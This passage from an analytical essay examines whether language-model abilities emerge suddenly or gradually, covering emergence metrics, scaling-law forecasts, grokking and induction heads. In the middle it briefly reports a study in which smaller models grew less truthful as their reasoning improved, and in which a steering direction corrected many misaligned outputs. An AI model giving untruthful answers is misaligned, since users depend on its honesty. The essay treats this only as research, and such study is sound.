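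The index can also strongly support a category that doesn't exist. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated a trait that varied smoothly across a population and gave a diagnosis to the top 1%. When they sampled 2,000 people at random, the median index was 0.47, which is ambiguous. When they combined 1,000 random people with 1,000 diagnosed people, it rose to 0.88, which strongly favours a category. A standard clustering method also found two groups in the combined sample.

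Toffalini and colleagues found the same pattern in real studies of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and language impairment. Researchers reported categories in 20 of the 31 analyses where they had clearly or probably combined samples in this way, and in only 8 of the other 54. Autism was one of the six most plausible categories in the 2020 analysis, but all four studies that reported it as a distinct category had combined samples to some degree.

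Researchers who compare a few small free models with a few of the largest commercial ones are combining samples in much the same way. Developers tend to train models in a handful of standard sizes, so a gap between clusters may appear only because nobody trained models of the sizes in between. Taxometric studies also need many cases. The median sample in the 2020 data was about 965, far more than the number of separately trained models in most AI studies.

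### Signs of a sudden transition in children

Young children often think that pouring juice from a wide glass into a narrow one makes more juice, while older children know that the amount stays the same. Jean Piaget took changes like this to mark stages of development, and psychologists have long argued about whether the stages are real. In 1992, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed testing this by looking for signs taken from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how smooth changes in conditions can have sudden effects.

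A simple equation produces the main signs. Suppose a system settles at a value x that satisfies

α + 3x − x³ = 0,

where α is some condition that changes slowly. Start with α well below −2. As α increases, x creeps up and reaches −1 when α reaches 2. Beyond that point there is no nearby value at which the system can settle, so x jumps to 2. If α then decreases, x doesn't jump back at the same point. It creeps down to 1 and drops to −2 only when α reaches −2.

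When α is between −2 and 2, the system can settle in a low state or a high one, which gives two clusters of cases (bimodality). x never settles between −1 and 1, so the middle values are inaccessible. The system also switches at different values of α on the way up and on the way down (hysteresis). If 3x is changed to −3x, all these signs disappear, and x rises smoothly with α and comes back down by the same path.

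To look for hysteresis in a child close to the transition, you could repeat the juice task with narrower and narrower glasses, then with wider and wider ones, and see whether the child's answer changes at a different width in each direction.

Each sign can also appear without a sharp boundary. Middle values will be missing if a child can answer only "same" or "more". A system that responds slowly seems to show hysteresis, as an oven does when it stays hot after you turn it down, so you have to let the system settle before each measurement. Van der Maas and Molenaar also expected results to vary more near a transition. But right-or-wrong answers vary most when the chance of a right answer, p, is 50% anyway, because their variance is p(1 − p).

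To look for hysteresis in a neural network, researchers could gradually change the mix of training data, let the network settle at each step, and then reverse the changes. To test for hysteresis in size, they could remove a trained network's connections a few at a time and then restore them, training the network further at each step.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and averaged the results over five runs. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve. Several other statistics changed direction at about the same point in training, which Hong and Hong consider independent evidence of a transition. They leave hysteresis to future work.

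At least two of these statistics aren't independent. Hong and Hong counted the correct words in blocks of 21 and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio started near 1 and fell for correct words, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. But if each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the other words, the number of correct words in a block has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 − p. For incorrect words it is p. The two ratios would therefore swap even if the model made steadily fewer mistakes.

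They also found that the variety of incorrect words peaked during the change, and took this as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier between two stable states. That is possible, but a learner who starts attempting longer words will make more kinds of mistakes at first even without a barrier. An average over five runs also can't show whether each run jumped, because jumps at slightly different times would average out to the same S-shape.

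### Does the change sharpen as the system grows?

Iron's magnetism fades smoothly to zero as the metal is heated to about 770 °C. Physicists still count this as a true transition, so the absence of two clusters or of hysteresis doesn't rule one out. They can identify such transitions by finite-size scaling. In a finite system, the change covers a range that narrows as the system grows, and it happens at an exact point only in an infinitely large system.

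Voting works in a similar way. Suppose each of *n* people votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a yes majority climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of *p* that is about

1.28/√n

wide. With 101 voters, it does so as *p* goes from 43.6% to 56.4%. With 10,001 voters, the range is only 49.4% to 50.6%. The average share of yes votes, on the other hand, is just *p*, and it rises at the same rate however many people vote.

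The test is to measure the same change in systems of several sizes. A true transition becomes steeper as the system grows and converges on a definite point, while a gradient keeps about the same width. This test can mislead, as the voting example shows. The majority result becomes sharper in larger elections because of the rule for counting votes, even though individual voters behave no differently.

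To use finite-size scaling on neural networks, you need one variable to change and another to serve as the size of the system. If the claim is that an ability appears as models grow, model size is already the variable being changed, so it can't also be the system size. You could instead measure the ability against the amount of training data and repeat the experiment with networks of several widths.

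Alpay and Kilictas do have two variables, the size of a model, N, and the depth within it, γ, measured as a share of its layers. They write down the standard scaling formula for the average of their score,

m(γ; N) ≈ N^(−β/ν) × f((γ − γ_c) N^(1/ν)),

where γ_c is the critical depth and f is one function for all sizes. If the formula is right, suitably rescaled results from models of every size should fall on a single curve. They present this as a hypothesis and report no attempt to fit it. They put the critical depth at about 42% of the way through the layers, where the average score in their 30-billion model jumps from about 0.69 to 0.90. But they define the critical depth as the place where the largest step occurs, and every network has a largest step somewhere, even if it changes almost steadily. Their models also came from several developers, and the largest was built for reasoning, so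 differences between them may have little to do with size.

### Intervening on the mechanism

A boundary can also be a change of mechanism, which none of these tests examines directly. Researchers can examine a suspected mechanism in a neural network by altering it, as Li's team did when they changed the Othello network's internal representation of the board.

Suppose larger models in some family can add because of a new circuit for carrying. Disabling it should then reduce the larger models to roughly the smaller models' level and barely affect the smaller ones. If all the models add in the same way and the larger ones are just more reliable, disabling the circuit should do some damage at every size. Both kinds of result can mislead. A model may stop adding because the circuit supports addition without performing it, as a power cable does for a computer. And if a network has a backup circuit,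 disabling the main one may seem to have no effect.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, did try an intervention, and also ran more of the other checks than the other three preprints did. Amin compared 63 models from 16 families on a benchmark of everyday reasoning and one of truthfulness. In many families of small models, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved, whereas in larger ones the two rose together. Amin measured this "coupling" by the change in truthfulness for each point gained in reasoning, and says that the change from negative to positive is "not gradual". But the fitted formula is

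coupling = γ₀ × log₁₀(N / N_c),

where N is the number of parameters, N_c is the critical size and γ₀ is a constant for each training recipe. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and nothing special happens to it when it crosses zero. An overdrawn bank account crosses zero in the same way if you pay in £10 a week. The crossing point isn't well pinned down either. For the Pythia family it is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and among families with a crossing it ranges from 0.12 to 7 billion.

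Amin added a "truth direction" to the internal activity of models below the critical size, which corrected 60% of their misaligned outputs without retraining. This suggests that the smaller models already contained something the direction could act on, so it is hardly evidence that a new mechanism appears at the critical size. Amin also searched 40 models for attention heads in which reasoning and truthfulness competed and found none in 38 of them, which doesn't look like a change of internal organisation either.

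### Forecasting the crossing

A researcher can also use smaller models to forecast at what scale larger ones will reach some score, and record the forecast before anyone trains them. If a simple trend from the smaller models predicts this correctly, that is good evidence of a gradient. If the trend fails, there may be a boundary, but the researcher may also have chosen the wrong trend or measured too few models. A theory that predicts where the break will come and what will be different beyond it would be much better evidence of a boundary. For example, the XOR proof shows that a single unit of the kind described earlier can never compute XOR, and that adding a hidden layer makes it possible.

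Small errors in low scores can ruin a forecast based on them. In the imaginary family above, the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters should get about one and four questions right on a 100-question test. A logistic curve fitted through those two scores reaches 50% at about 9.5 billion parameters, close to the true 10 billion. But if luck changes the scores to two and three, the forecast becomes about 660 billion. A failed forecast is therefore weak evidence of a boundary unless the tests were long enough to measure low scores accurately.

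Amin fitted an equation to the Pythia models and used it to predict the benchmark scores of three Llama-2 models, with an average error of 5.6%. That is a fair test of the equation, but it didn't require predicting a crossing, because all three models have at least 7 billion parameters and no family was found to have a critical size above that. The OLMo family adds very little support, although Amin counts it as independent confirmation. Its coupling is zero at the expected size, but that size came from a calibration on OLMo's own scores.

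| Test | If there is a boundary | If there is a gradient | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One steep curve | Steep rise | Steep or gentle rise | The axis and the choice of models affect the steepness |
| Dip test | Two clusters remain as cases are added near the line | The gap fills in | Questions of equal difficulty create clusters, and overlapping groups merge |
| Taxometrics | Measures vary together most where the groups mix | They vary together about equally throughout | Combining separate samples creates a false category |
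| Transition signs | Two clusters, no stable middle values, different switching points up and down | One path in both directions | Slow responses look like hysteresis, and some true transitions lack these signs |
| Finite-size scaling | The change sharpens as the system grows | Its width stays about the same | A majority rule can sharpen a result by itself |
| Intervention | Disabling the mechanism matters only above the line | It matters on both sides | The damage may be too general, or a backup may take over |
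| Forecast | A simple trend fails, but a theory of the mechanism may succeed | A simple trend succeeds | Low scores are noisy, and a failed forecast may only mean a poor choice of trend |

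## Whether abilities jump as models grow

As language models grow, their text prediction improves at a steady rate, but their scores on some tasks stay near chance through several model sizes and then rise steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of these rises as contested.

Researchers measure text prediction by the loss. If a model gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.22 for p = 0.8 and 2.3 for p = 0.1. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss, and a scaling law describes how this average falls with scale. For a fixed amount of training text, a common form is

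loss = E + (N₀/N)^a,

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and *a* are constants that researchers fit to the data, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. If *a* were 0.3, every tenfold increase in parameters would halve the distance to E. The curve has no special point at which anything new happens. Zhao cautions that such a law may summarise what models do without explaining what causes it.

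### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, accepted that scaling curves for loss hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, but argued that some abilities can't be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, they looked for scores that stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance, and they compared this jump to a phase transition.

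They collected dozens of examples, including these.

| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it appeared | Training computation (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
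| Answering truthfully when a common falsehood is tempting | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefiting from a chain of thought on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the words-in-context test when given one example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance without the major architectural changes they had proposed, so the earlier failure was due to a lack of scale rather than a limit of the design.

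In most of these rows, the ability appeared only in the largest model of its family, so the whole rise depends on one data point. Wei and colleagues also say that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can lower it. LLaMA-13B later beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters, so language models in general don't need 175 billion parameters to reach GPT-3's level on that exam.

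### The metric argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule had produced many of these jumps. Their argument goes like this:

1. The loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, suppose it is (c/N)^a, where c and *a* are constants.
2. The probability of getting a token right is therefore p = e^(−(c/N)^a), which rises smoothly towards 1.
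3. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and mistakes are independent, the model's accuracy is roughly p^L.
4. So accuracy can stay near zero while p improves a great deal, and then rise quickly.

Suppose an answer has 20 tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.001 |
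| 0.9 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

On a test with 100 questions, a model with p = 0.7 would most likely score zero. Someone who saw only that score would think it couldn't do the task, although it got 14 of every 20 tokens right. Counting wrong tokens instead would show errors falling steadily, from six per 20 tokens to two to a fraction of one. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore attribute the apparent jumps to the scoring rule, short tests, and the small number of large models on most graphs. They admit that mistakes aren't independent, but think that treating them as independent is accurate enough to reproduce the published curves.

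The exponent L does less than it seems to, however. The formula for accuracy is

p^L = e^(−L(c/N)^a) = e^(−(cL^(1/a)/N)^a),

so a longer answer has exactly the same effect as a larger value of c. On the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, this slides the curve to the right without making it any steeper. Accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% over a 22^(1/a)-fold increase in size, however long the answer is. Short answers look less sudden only because the smallest models on the graph are already partway up the curve.

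The formula therefore explains why a curve starts flat, while the steepness of the climb depends on *a*. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that scores on three-digit addition rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The formula fits these scores if *a* is about 0.8 or 0.9, meaning the loss on the answers fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. Loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly. So even if the metric argument is right about addition, it doesn't explain why models improved so much faster at addition than at text in general, though fast improvement can still be gradual.

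Wei and colleagues had already made part of this argument. They warned that requiring long answers to match exactly could hide gradual progress, and found that the loss on correct answers to six tasks fell even while the scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because some jumps occur in multiple-choice tests, where the answer isn't a long string.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.28 and the most likely wrong option 0.30. If the right option's probability rises to 0.32, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. This explains a jump on one question, but the score on a whole test will jump only if many questions flip at about the same model size. The explanation therefore also assumes that the questions are similarly difficult for the models.

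### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their argument on the GPT-3 family, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact matches on answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as models grew. But performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct each one. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula p^L predicts.

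These results fit the argument well, but they come from only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Four points are too few to show whether a curve is smooth or jumps. Berti and colleagues add that the graph from the longer test has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look small.

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Emergent abilities appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the examples in a list Jason Wei compiled by hand: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. If abilities really jumped, we would expect to see jumps under other reasonable metrics too. The 92% figure would be stronger evidence if we knew how many of the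 tasks used those two metrics, because common metrics will account for many jumps whatever causes them.

The measure behind the first of these counts was also strict. It divides the total rise in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, and according to Berti and colleagues, a result had to exceed 100 to count. Four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. However, BIG-Bench has nearly 90,000 combinations of task, metric and model family (220 × 40 × 10), so a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

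For the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a cutoff, and the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Giving credit only when every character in a set was right produced similar results in networks that classified handwritten characters. This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump out of smooth improvement, but not that one did so in any particular language task.

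### When only a perfect answer counts

A bank account number with 19 of its 20 digits right is useless, so the exact-match score is the right one for deciding whether to rely on a model for that task. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want. The jump in the model's usefulness is real, but it can come from a small improvement in the model, just as one extra mark can turn a fail into a pass.

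Exact match can exaggerate a small improvement, but the smooth metric, token edit distance, can also misrepresent the underlying ability. Berti and colleagues point out that 2724 is only one edit away from the correct answer to 4237 + 5487, which is 9724, though it is wrong by 7,000. Partial credit can also hide a change of mechanism. A model that adds each column correctly but never carries would answer 9614, getting two of the four digits right. If a larger model had a circuit for carrying, its token edit distance would improve by only two, though the way it adds would have changed.

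Finding a smooth metric after a jump also isn't the same as predicting the jump. Taking the 20th root of almost any accuracy curve makes it flatter. Schaeffer and colleagues did more than this, because they predicted how longer answers and longer tests should affect the scores. But to forecast a jump, you would have to extend the smooth curve beyond the models you have and convert it back into an exact-match score. Wei and colleagues noted that they couldn't use their loss measurements to predict the scale at which an ability would appear.

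### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text, and plotted the models' scores on 12 datasets against their loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model with a lot of training did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

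On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the right next token a probability of about 11% (e^(−2.2)), as a geometric average over the text.

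To test the metric argument, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The first was the probability the model gave to the right option, which still showed the threshold. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in the LaMDA family. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. This score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

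Du and colleagues object that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Imagine a model that always puts 100% on option A. With four options, it is right a quarter of the time. It scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Neither model's answers depend on the question, but the second has half the Brier score of the first. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as improvement, and that improvement began near the threshold.

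This is a good objection to relying on the Brier score alone, though the score can also mislead in the other direction. A model that puts 100% on one option and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, much worse than 0.75, even though it clearly does better than chance. The probability given to the right option is therefore stronger evidence.

The evidence for a common threshold is weaker than four independent datasets would provide, because two are the same maths problems in different languages and the other two are similar exams. Du and colleagues checked continuous metrics only for the exams. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their own training text and way of splitting it into tokens. They think task difficulty explains why only some tasks have a threshold, because a reading test in much the same format as MMLU improved from the start.

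Du and colleagues' curves bend at a loss of 2.2. Scores climb gradually as the loss falls below that threshold, so some models have intermediate scores. If a categorical boundary is one with no intermediate cases, this boundary isn't categorical. The mechanism could still change at the bend, but Du and colleagues didn't look inside the models to check.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Berti and colleagues list several other tasks in which performance jumped even when answers could earn partial credit, including questions about the periodic table, transliteration from phonetic symbols, and translation from French. The translation example is weaker than it looks because its metric, BLEU, can behave much like exact match, as Schaeffer and colleagues show. BLEU compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation, so a perfect three-word answer, which contains no run of four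 words, can score zero.

A better case for a jump is a 2025 experiment described by Berti and colleagues. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text and tested how well models learned the facts. Learning changed sharply at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. The change appeared even in the loss on new text, which is a continuous measure. The explanation is how a network divides its limited capacity between the two kinds of text. This is good evidence of a real threshold in size, but remembering invented facts is quite far from understanding a subject.

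By contrast, a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, covered in the same survey, found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks in two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. These models came from many developers and were trained on different data. If each family had jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still look gradual, so the study is better evidence about models in general than about any one family. A curve with a single training run at each size can also mislead, because random differences in the starting weights can change a score substantially.

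Most of this work is compatible with the view that the choice of metric explains many, but not all, of the reported jumps. Wei and colleagues accepted that a metric can hide steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, only arguing that some of the claimed ones seem to be mirages. The disagreement is about how many jumps the choice of metric leaves unexplained, and what causes them.

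### Examples in the prompt

One proposed cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments for *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024) and concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Berti and colleagues report that the study tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a task about Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and one about the grammar of nonsense words.

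If that is right, larger models got better at one general ability that showed up in 20 tests, rather than acquiring 20 separate abilities. This would make the list of emergent abilities much less impressive, but it leaves open whether in-context learning itself arrived suddenly. A model that needs examples may also still have the ability being tested, as GPT-4's improvement in base 9 showed. Berti and colleagues also doubt that the findings apply to newer reasoning models, which are much stronger than the ones Lu and colleagues tested.

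### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Another explanation is that the flat part of the curve combines opposing trends on easy and hard questions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions from MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks by how well the smaller models did on them, then compared 56 models. Performance on the hardest questions got worse with scale before it got better, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. For a while, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat even though the models were changing a great deal. The score rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

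One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. On average, smaller models gave it a probability of only 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a better answer if the question didn't contain the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses. That could explain why performance on such questions falls at first.

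So a flat score doesn't mean that nothing is happening. But mixing easy and hard questions doesn't explain every steep rise. Wu and Lo also used a continuous score. Results on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply, while results on a test of questions in Persian improved smoothly.

### Forecasting larger models from smaller ones

In an early forecast of a large model's scores, OpenAI used models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. The overall trend was smooth, though performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

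Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, made the idea more general. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy Q on 12 benchmarks to

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where C is the training computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q so that guessing counts as zero. This is the formula from the metric argument, with computation in place of model size. They used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, and were off by two percentage points on average. The error was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. They also tried a formula that allows a break in the trend. Its average error was slightly larger, at 2.5 points, although each formula did better on six of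 the 12 benchmarks.

That is quite strong evidence that scores rise predictably once they have started to. But Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance when they fitted the curves, because such low scores are noisy. This is a sensible way to get a good fit, but it excludes the flat region that the emergence debate is about. A factor of 6.7 in computation is also less than the factor of about 13 between the GPT-3 models that did and didn't manage four-digit sums.

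In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with the loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. They sort the other 28 into five kinds of irregularity, of which only "breakthrough" scaling resembles emergence. In the other four, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy or showed no trend.

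Some irregularities came from how the studies were set up. On one common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. On another test, there seemed to be no trend because the models' losses were too similar.

More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) addresses the easier problem of ranking models rather than predicting their exact scores. Both are useful to developers, but if a forecaster can learn any shape of curve, its success is little evidence of whether a boundary exists, because it could learn to predict a jump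 too.

Wu and Lo tried a much harder test, forecasting a rise from the flat region alone. Using only models from before the rise, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two and converted the result into accuracy. This predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve did on the three datasets they tried. However, they had located the start of the rise by eye, using the larger models' scores, and they chose the shapes of their curves after seeing how the two groups of questions behaved. A forecaster in 2020 with only the small models wouldn't have known where the rise would start or how the two groups would behave.

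## Sudden learning within and across training runs

Researchers can save copies of a network during training and test each copy to find out whether the network learned an ability suddenly. They can also train the same design hundreds of times to see how much the result depends on chance.

### Memorising first, generalising much later

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers learning arithmetic and similar tasks soon got every training example right but failed on new ones. Long afterwards, the networks began to get the new ones right. Beckmann and Queloz report that a researcher discovered this after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. The delayed improvement became known as grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

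Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered the clock-face network that Beckmann and Queloz use as their main example of principled understanding. The network adds numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 comes to 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them, about 3,800. Its accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100%, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training sums), when it rose to nearly 100%.

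By then the network had a general method. It turns each number n into an angle, wn, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is right. It combines the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), because a single value barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by eight still scores 0.998. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

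Nanda's team checked this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies increased the loss a lot. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions worse.

### What changed before the score did

Once the researchers knew the final method, they looked for it in earlier copies of the network using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when the five frequencies are removed. A network that has memorised those sums hardly uses the frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. The loss rises as the network comes to rely on rotation.

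| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training and new sums | Internal measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training sums, stays high on new ones | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on new sums | Restricted loss keeps falling, and the weights shrink sharply |

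So for 8,000 epochs, the network was building its new method while its scores barely moved. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily pulls weights towards zero, pushed it towards the rotation circuit because that circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. The delay also depends on the amount of data. With enough training sums, the loss on training sums and new sums fell sharply together.

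*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the late jump to noise. On a new sum, the memorised answers are useless and interfere with the circuit's output. As a simple illustration, suppose memory gives each of the 113 possible answers a random score with a standard deviation of 1, and the circuit adds *s* to the right answer's score. The right answer then scores highest about 8% of the time if *s* is 1, two thirds of the time if *s* is 3, and 99% of the time if *s* is 5. Accuracy can therefore rise sharply while the circuit strengthens steadily or the noise fades steadily.

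So the network gradually switched to a different kind of mechanism, but its answers changed abruptly. By the working definition this is a categorical boundary, because the mechanism changes, even though many copies from the middle of training use a mixture of both methods. Two criteria for understanding also lead to different conclusions here. At epoch 9,000, someone who judged the network by its answers to new sums would conclude that it had only memorised, while someone who could see the circuit would conclude that it had a general method but that memorised answers were overriding it.

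I would not describe every part of the change as gradual. The restricted loss curve bends when grokking begins, and the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies quite sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues also couldn't have used their measures to forecast the jump, because they needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for. They say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

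The measures don't transfer easily either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a good indicator of progress for addition on a clock face was the wrong one for multiplication. Even for addition, different training settings can produce a different circuit, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Researchers call this circuit the "pizza" to distinguish it from Nanda's "clock".

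### Induction heads

In grokking, the training loss stays flat while the circuit forms, but one change in language models is large enough to leave a visible bump in the loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this change to the circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next.

When a transformer processes the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head in an early layer adds to each token's encoding a record of the token before it, so the encoding of "sat" includes the fact that it followed "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to attend to "sat" and makes it a more likely prediction. The induction head needs the earlier head's output, so this pair can't form in a transformer with only one layer.

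"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each gained from context by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. Early in training, every model with more than one layer improved sharply on this measure over a short period, during which its induction heads also formed. Altering the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time shifted the improvement to that time too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the benefit of context.

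That is strong causal evidence for small models. For large ones, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational, and Olsson and colleagues call their overall case circumstantial. Still, it helps answer whether in-context learning itself arrives suddenly, which Lu and colleagues' study left open. On this measure it does, at least over training time. This doesn't imply that it arrives suddenly as models get bigger, since even quite small models acquire it.

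*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found much the same in a more controlled experiment. A small transformer had to pick the right label from two in its context. It picked one of the two at random for a while, and then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction circuits formed. Heads in the first layer contributed directly to its answers earlier in training, but by the end, removing their direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so here too a new mechanism had replaced an old one.

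An apparently single ability can also turn out to be two. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on several interrupted series of numerical observations, each with its own label. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume that series. It learned to continue a resumed series long before it learned to restart one from its label. After the restart, the model can identify the series from the latest observation, so it no longer needs the label. The two steps used separate circuits, and the gap appeared even though the researchers measured errors on a continuous scale. They found a similar gap in OLMo, a language model whose developers publish copies from throughout training. It could continue a translation before it could reliably produce the first token.

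### Smooth loss as a sum of small steps

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly, which seems strange if networks learn some things suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the loss is smooth because it averages over a huge number of small skills, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not.

Rank the skills by how often text requires them, and suppose the *k*-th skill comes up with a frequency proportional to

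k^−(α+1),

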